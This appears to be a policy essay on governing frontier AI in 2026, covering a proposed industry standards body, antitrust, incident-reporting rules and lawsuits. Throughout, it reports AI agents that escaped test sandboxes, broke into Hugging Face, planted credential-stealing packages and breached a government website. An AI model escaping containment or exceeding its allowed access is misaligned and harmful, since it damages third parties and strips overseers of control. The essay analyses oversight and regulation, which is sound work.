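| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The plan in late September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it | Washington backs it | None |
| Who takes part | Most brokers that deal with the public, by law | Developers that volunteer, then every frontier developer in the US market | Undecided |
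| What it can do to them | Fine or expel them | Eventually, keep a model that fails off the US market | Undecided |

The comparison with FINRA therefore overstates the Standards Authority's power. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business because the expulsion has legal force, while a developer that left the Standards Authority would lose its membership and perhaps some of its reputation.

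The new body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also set out what developers must do to keep the voluntary promises they have made. These tasks would fill gaps. For instance, the signatories of the Joint Commitment have to hire auditors, but nobody has yet defined what a competent auditor of a frontier model needs to know. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, as some members wanted, or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

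Its scope is more contentious. The working group expected the first evaluations to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, but the Standards Authority would set the thresholds for who needs one later. Critics told The Information that this could keep competitors out. If an evaluation cost $5 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while a developer of open models with $50 million would spend a tenth of its revenue. A threshold could have this effect whether it reflected the danger accurately or large companies chose it for their own benefit.

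The candidates for its leadership also raise doubts about its independence. The working group considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as scientific advisers. Both know the subject well, but METR evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, so its founder would be helping to write standards for her own organisation's work. 李 notes that the group had not approached everyone on its list.

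The Standards Authority was still a plan in early December 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, but none of them appears to have announced a launch. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, described it as a proposal whose enforcement powers nobody had set out.

### When cooperation may be illegal

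Competitors that agree on safety measures may break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. The risk depends on the agreement. If companies share a method for testing whether a model can hack a bank, they can still compete on price, speed and quality. A court would be more suspicious of an agreement to release models more slowly, because customers would wait longer for new models.

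A good motive may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Several executives can hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it, so the subscribers will need evidence that the companies made commitments to each other. The private talks about a standards body are an obvious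 place to look, but a plan to test models together would not in itself be an agreement to slow development.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

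With guidance, companies would know how officials intend to treat their cooperation. The Federal Trade Commission enforces antitrust law and its chairman helps lead the task force, so the commission seems unlikely to sue over meetings the task force arranged. Subscribers can still sue, and a president's signature does not protect the companies from those suits. An exemption from them would require a statute.

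Antitrust law can also protect the public from a bad safety standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a private fire-safety association to vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. The Supreme Court held that the association's role in setting standards did not give the steel makers antitrust immunity. A broad antitrust exemption for the Standards Authority might remove this protection from developers of open models, who fear similar treatment.

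The lack of an exemption also has a drawback. In the earlier example of five companies with equally capable models, filters reduce the risk only if all five install them. Antitrust law leaves each company free to install its own filter, or to delay training alone as Anthropic did in November, but it makes a joint promise to do either much riskier, even when one would protect people better.

### Flexible agreements or deals without a standard

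Bailey calls the events of June "vibe policymaking", a series of separate deals with no clear standard, public explanation or predictable process. Each improvised decision becomes a precedent for the next. Foreign governments and customers cannot tell whether an American restriction reflects a real danger. States fill the gap with their own laws, creating the patchwork that the industry says it wants to avoid.

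The argument for such agreements is that they can change as fast as the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that advances in AI had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete. The Joint Commitment offers some support for this view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by the end of September six companies had promised to stop their models from doing such things. The EU's Code of Practice took experts more than nine months to draft, and SB 53 took about as long to become law.

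This speed has been most useful for deciding which hazards to cover, but it has not yet produced a limit on any of them. An agency could stay flexible without secrecy by revising a published threshold every three months, and developers would at least know which threshold applied to the model they were about to release. The June restriction gave the government flexibility, but Anthropic had no chance to adapt before its customers lost access.

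A negotiated arrangement is also easy to reverse. Officials can drop a pointless review without asking Congress, but they can also drop a useful one, and a company can stop taking part when a rival does.

Law professor Stavros Gadinis takes a position between these two in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He argues that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. This answers the worry that a president might use a safety agency to reward or punish companies. But if an industry body did this work without public oversight, the largest companies might use it the same way.

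### Replacing agreements with rules

Bailey proposes deciding how to respond before the next emergency. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have proposed scoring the risks of AI models much as security experts score software flaws. Bailey would assign a fixed response to each level of severity. At a low score, for instance, the developer might have 30 days to repair a weakness. At a high score, it might have to suspend access until an outside tester confirmed the repair.

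Under such a scheme, Anthropic could have looked up what consequence the weakness in Fable 5 carried, and outsiders could have asked whether officials scored it correctly. But the scale would still come from four companies it would bind, so a government adopting it would need to check whether they had set the threshold for suspension higher than the danger justified.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has also called on the federal government to establish formal safety standards and a regulatory body, according to ETV Bharat. The company's strategy of "reverse federalism" in the states likewise aims for federal rules.

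Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
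| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, developers' liability for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

Any of these would give the government a clearer legal basis than export controls for a decision like the one in June. Under the MONITOR Act, the argument over Fable 5 would also have taken place before customers depended on the model. But somebody would still have to decide how much danger justifies blocking a model. The FRONTIER Act would leave that decision without a binding federal standard, so a developer might again learn the limit only when its model crossed it.

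The SAFE AI Act would do the most to fill gaps in officials' knowledge, because evaluators inside a company could see unreleased models and unreported incidents. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

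## How the meaning of a standard is settled after adoption

Even if Congress passed one of these bills, people would still disagree about what it required. Rules for frontier AI depend on words such as "reasonable", "acceptable" and "serious", which legislators often choose because they cannot agree on more exact wording. The developer usually interprets these words first, for instance when it decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. An official may then disagree, and a few of these disputes reach a judge.

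### River inspectors and the meaning of pollution

The classic research on this stage of regulation is Keith Hawkins's *Environment and enforcement* (1984), a study of pollution control on English rivers. During 30 months of fieldwork, Hawkins accompanied water pollution officers as they dealt with factories and farms.

An Act of 1951 prohibited discharging waste into a river without permission, and a firm was liable even if it had been careful. But Parliament gave the water authorities almost no guidance on how much pollution to permit, as Reiss (1985) explains in the book review *Compliance Without Coercion*. Each authority negotiated a separate licence, called a consent, with each firm.

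The bargaining continued after a firm had its consent. Officers sympathised with family farms, for which remedies were often expensive. If a site did not suit the most effective equipment, they accepted a plan that left more pollution in the river. They expected more of a firm that could afford it, provided the cost did not badly damage its competitive position. They also tolerated some discharges as long as the public did not notice and the firm did not make a habit of it. Hawkins concluded that pollution was in practice "an organizational and moral rather than a legal construct".

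Officers prosecuted only as a last resort, but they relied on the threat of prosecution. They exaggerated both how likely it was and how heavy the penalty would be, a tactic Hawkins called "bargain and bluff". Suppose treating its waste would cost a firm £5,000, the fine for polluting is £1,000, and officers prosecute one case in ten. If the firm knew this, it would expect to pay only £100 on average for polluting. It will treat its waste only if it believes the fine and the odds of prosecution are much higher. The bluff works because officers, who usually know less than the firm, know more about fines and prosecutions.

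Bluffing would work less well on an AI developer, whose lawyers can look up the maximum fine. Reiss thought the general remedy was to give officials penalties strong enough that they did not need to bluff.

Officers compared each negotiated limit with earlier cases because they knew that a firm would complain if its neighbour got better terms, and a fairly clear idea of the standard emerged from these comparisons. Reiss adds that American studies found similar bargaining, although American agencies start from general written rules. *Policing Pollution* (1982), a British study of factory waste in public sewers, also examined how officers' views of the costs to traders and to society influenced enforcement.

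AI officials have only a handful of developers to compare. They also have no equivalent of the river officers' most basic tool, the water sample, which anyone can take downstream of a factory. They have to rely on each developer to report what happens inside its test environment.

### What counts as a "serious" incident in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". As the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains, the Act defines a serious incident by its results:

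- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use. They did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence suggests a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The only remaining criterion in the Act's definition is harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects. Under a literal reading, then, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

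The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. It states in its guidelines that serious incidents include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The Code of Practice similarly requires signatories to report any serious cybersecurity breach that their model directly or indirectly led to.

The argument for this reading is that EU courts interpret a provision in light of its purpose and context as well as its wording. Reporting exists so that developers tell the AI Office about dangers only they can see, and the Code lists cyberattacks among the main ones. A definition that left out most cyberattacks would defeat that purpose. The argument against it is that legislators listed four results, which do not include a cybersecurity breach, and the guidelines and the Code cannot add a fifth because neither binds a court. A developer facing a fine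 could also object that it should not be punished for breaking a duty it could not find in the law.

The Institute for Law & AI finds the Commission's reading compelling, and the reading is convincing as an account of what reporting is for. The objection about fairness is stronger for developers that did not sign the Code. OpenAI signed it and so accepted the broader wording, but Meta refused and has only the Commission's opinion to go on.

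Other parts of the rule are also uncertain. A breach "related to the model" might mean only an attack on the model, but the Commission's examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which implies that the model can be the attacker. The Act generally covers only models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. Had the internal model acted alone, the danger would have been the same, but the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

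OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health website. OpenAI may have had a defensible legal reason for each decision. But the AI Office can correct a developer's reading of a standard only if it hears about the incident, so a narrow reading can go unchallenged for a long time.

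All three incidents happened before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers under these rules, so they are weak evidence of how developers will behave now. The Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and has promised them "increased trust". Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down.

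This publicly stated approach resembles the river officers' preference for cooperation, though it is less clear how strong a threat backs it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that overseeing agents takes deep expertise and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide. They add that the Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, which could delay a response when an agent causes trouble.

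The Institute for Law & AI proposes that the AI Office clarify the definition, including whether it covers near misses. It also suggests shielding developers from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. Developers would then have less reason to resist a broad reading, but a careless company could avoid a fine by reporting promptly. The Institute's milder version, which avoids much of this problem, would have the AI Office treat a developer that reported all its incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring it.

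### Three lawsuits over escaped agents

California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in either, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Three lawsuits filed in San Francisco that autumn relied on older, more general laws.

The first plaintiff was the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. In November four other nonprofits jointly sued five developers, and four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI.

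| | LASST, September | Four nonprofits, November | California, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | OpenAI |
| Duty alleged | Not to enter other people's computers without permission | Not to keep building systems that break the law and that nobody can reliably control | Not to mislead the public about safety or endanger it through unsafe tests |
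| What a court must decide | Whether a company acts intentionally when its agents break in unprompted | Whether a judge should restrain the leading developers under general business law | Whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading, and whether the danger outweighs the value of testing in this way |

LASST relies on a state law against intentionally accessing computers without authorisation, but OpenAI's staff did not tell the agents to attack Hugging Face. A court could treat the agents' purpose as the company's own, much as courts often hold employers responsible for what employees do at work. If it decides instead that a person must have intended the intrusion, the law will not cover most break-ins by agents, however poor the company's precautions.

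LASST must also show that it has a right to sue, because it was not itself hacked. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST claims that it had to divert resources to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. This argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where California's supreme court accepted that an organisation can sue over unfair competition if it spent resources responding to a threat to its mission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

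California's case is broader. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight. The state claims that the company instead removed safeguards from experimental models, broke its own internal policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It argues that this conduct violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

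OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it also said it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The factual part of this reply is well supported, because Google, Anthropic and Meta also confirmed that month or earlier that models had escaped test environments. But a failing does not become reasonable because others share it, as with the tugs that lacked working radios.

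The answer would be stronger if no developer knew how to prevent such escapes. Even then, a court could ask why the company ran the tests. And at least one precaution seems to have been available. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

The penalty also depends on what counts as a violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint names two OpenAI organisations and more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of agents. If each occasion were one violation by each organisation, the total would be about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Hugging Face separately recorded about 17,600 actions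 by the intruding agents. If each action were one violation by each organisation, the total would be about $88 million. The state also seeks court orders, including one to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more than either total.

### Whether a court finds a duty or makes one

NPR reported that Bonta, at the press conference announcing the suit, called the law simple and said that nobody may build or test something dangerous "without proper safeguards". On this view, the duty already existed and the court only has to apply it. A developer could answer that nobody had defined "proper" for a test involving hundreds of AI agents.

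Legal philosophers have long argued over cases like this. H.L.A. Hart held in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have a settled core and an uncertain edge. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars, but it does not determine whether roller skates are excluded, so a judge must choose. Ronald Dworkin objected, most fully in *Law's Empire* (1986), that judges in hard cases should look for the principles that best justify the existing law. On his view, a party may have a right to win even if no rule clearly covers its case.

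The state's claim about misleading statements is close to Hart's core. If OpenAI said that it constantly monitored its tests but did not, the court can use that statement as the standard and does not need a new one for AI safety.

The judge has more to decide on the nuisance claim. One incident cited in the complaint happened on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that an agent escaped during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but training did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before people intervened.

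Suppose the court rules that two hours was too long. No rule available to OpenAI in September set a limit of two hours or ten minutes, so the court would be creating that part of the standard, and the next developer would probably treat the ruling as a limit. But if the evidence showed that an automatic stop would have been cheap, the court could base its ruling on the old principle that a company should take a cheap precaution against a serious danger. Dworkin's account fits the court's use of that principle, while Hart's fits its decision about how many minutes are too many.

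The four nonprofits ask the court to make a much larger choice. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the five developers "must be stopped", and uses the developers' own warnings as evidence. It quotes Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

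These statements help show that the developers knew about the danger, but they do not establish how much danger the law allows. To halt development because it is too risky, the court would have to choose a risk tolerance for most of an industry. Judges often leave such decisions to legislatures, and this judge would have little existing law to guide the choice.

No court had ruled on these questions by the time California sued, and the parties may settle before one does. In a settlement, they would negotiate the wording of the duty again, this time with a possible court order if they fail to agree.

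### How incidents change a bargain

Some security experts had long expected that only a real accident, a "Three Mile Island for AI", would move policymakers, Fortune (2026) reported the day after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had its own records and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own computers, outsiders might have learned nothing.

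The disclosure led to others. By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told the state's investigators about more than 80. The higher figure gives legislators a better idea of how often containment fails, though it does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. California still accuses the company of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

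A company has a reason to resist such requests, because evidence changes how much it should pay to settle. Suppose a court order would cost a developer 100 units and fighting the case would cost 10. If the developer expects to lose with probability *p*, it should accept any settlement that costs less than 100*p* + 10. At a 40 percent chance of losing, it would pay up to 50. If investigators then find internal warnings that raise the chance to 70 percent, it would pay up to 80.

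Incidents can also revive demands that had failed. In September 2025, California's legislators dropped even a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down their models. A year later Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed an executive order to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models that escape control. The order also called for recommendations on broadening the definition of incidents that developers must report.

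The Institute for Law & AI has proposed that developers report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, any theft of unreleased weights and any case in which a model got around its developer's controls, whether or not harm followed. Officials could more easily check whether such an event occurred than whether it "materially increased" the risk of catastrophe, which SB 53 now leaves partly to the developer to judge. The Institute would also let the state emergency office add new types of incident without a new law. The definition of a reportable incident could then change faster, and developers would have a new place to contest it.

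A reform that follows one accident may focus too much on preventing a repeat. Break-ins by agents leave traces on other companies' computers, but a model that helps someone plan a biological attack may leave no evidence outside the developer's records. The Institute for Law & AI addresses this by including warning signs from other kinds of risk.

The incidents also did not make developers accept every form of outside scrutiny. In September, while the heads of four leading companies were supporting a slowdown, Anthropic declined to submit its model Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Britain's testing scheme was voluntary, so the company could refuse.

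### Australia begins with the general words

Australia plans to remove that option. In September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics website in June. Seven weeks later, on 10 November, his government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company operating in the country.

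Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for companies: secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties" and receive technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

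Most of these duties had precedents in American laws and the EU's code, and each matched advice a parliamentary committee had sent the prime minister in October. The incident therefore explains the timing, and probably the decision to make the duties compulsory, better than it explains their content.

The government left the definitions to consultation and drafting. It has not said what makes a company a frontier developer, which incidents developers must report or how quickly they must report them. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover far fewer models than the EU's. It might also miss models like the internal one behind the Hugging Face break-in, since public data do not show whether that model exceeded the threshold.

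The meaning of "incident" is just as important. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate government review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider compulsory reporting, within a fixed time, of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. If the final law included such a requirement, a developer might have to report an agent that disabled its own monitoring, even if the agent never left the company's computers. Developers could reasonably reply that they see minor misbehaviour constantly, and that reporting all of it would make the important cases harder to find.

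Developers will also want to know what the government may do with their reports. The parliamentary committee recommended limits on using voluntarily disclosed information against the company that supplied it, and the review recommended exploring similar protection. The November announcement mentioned no such protection. Without it, a company would have more to fear from reporting a doubtful case, and its lawyers would have good reason to read "incident" as narrowly as the final wording allows.
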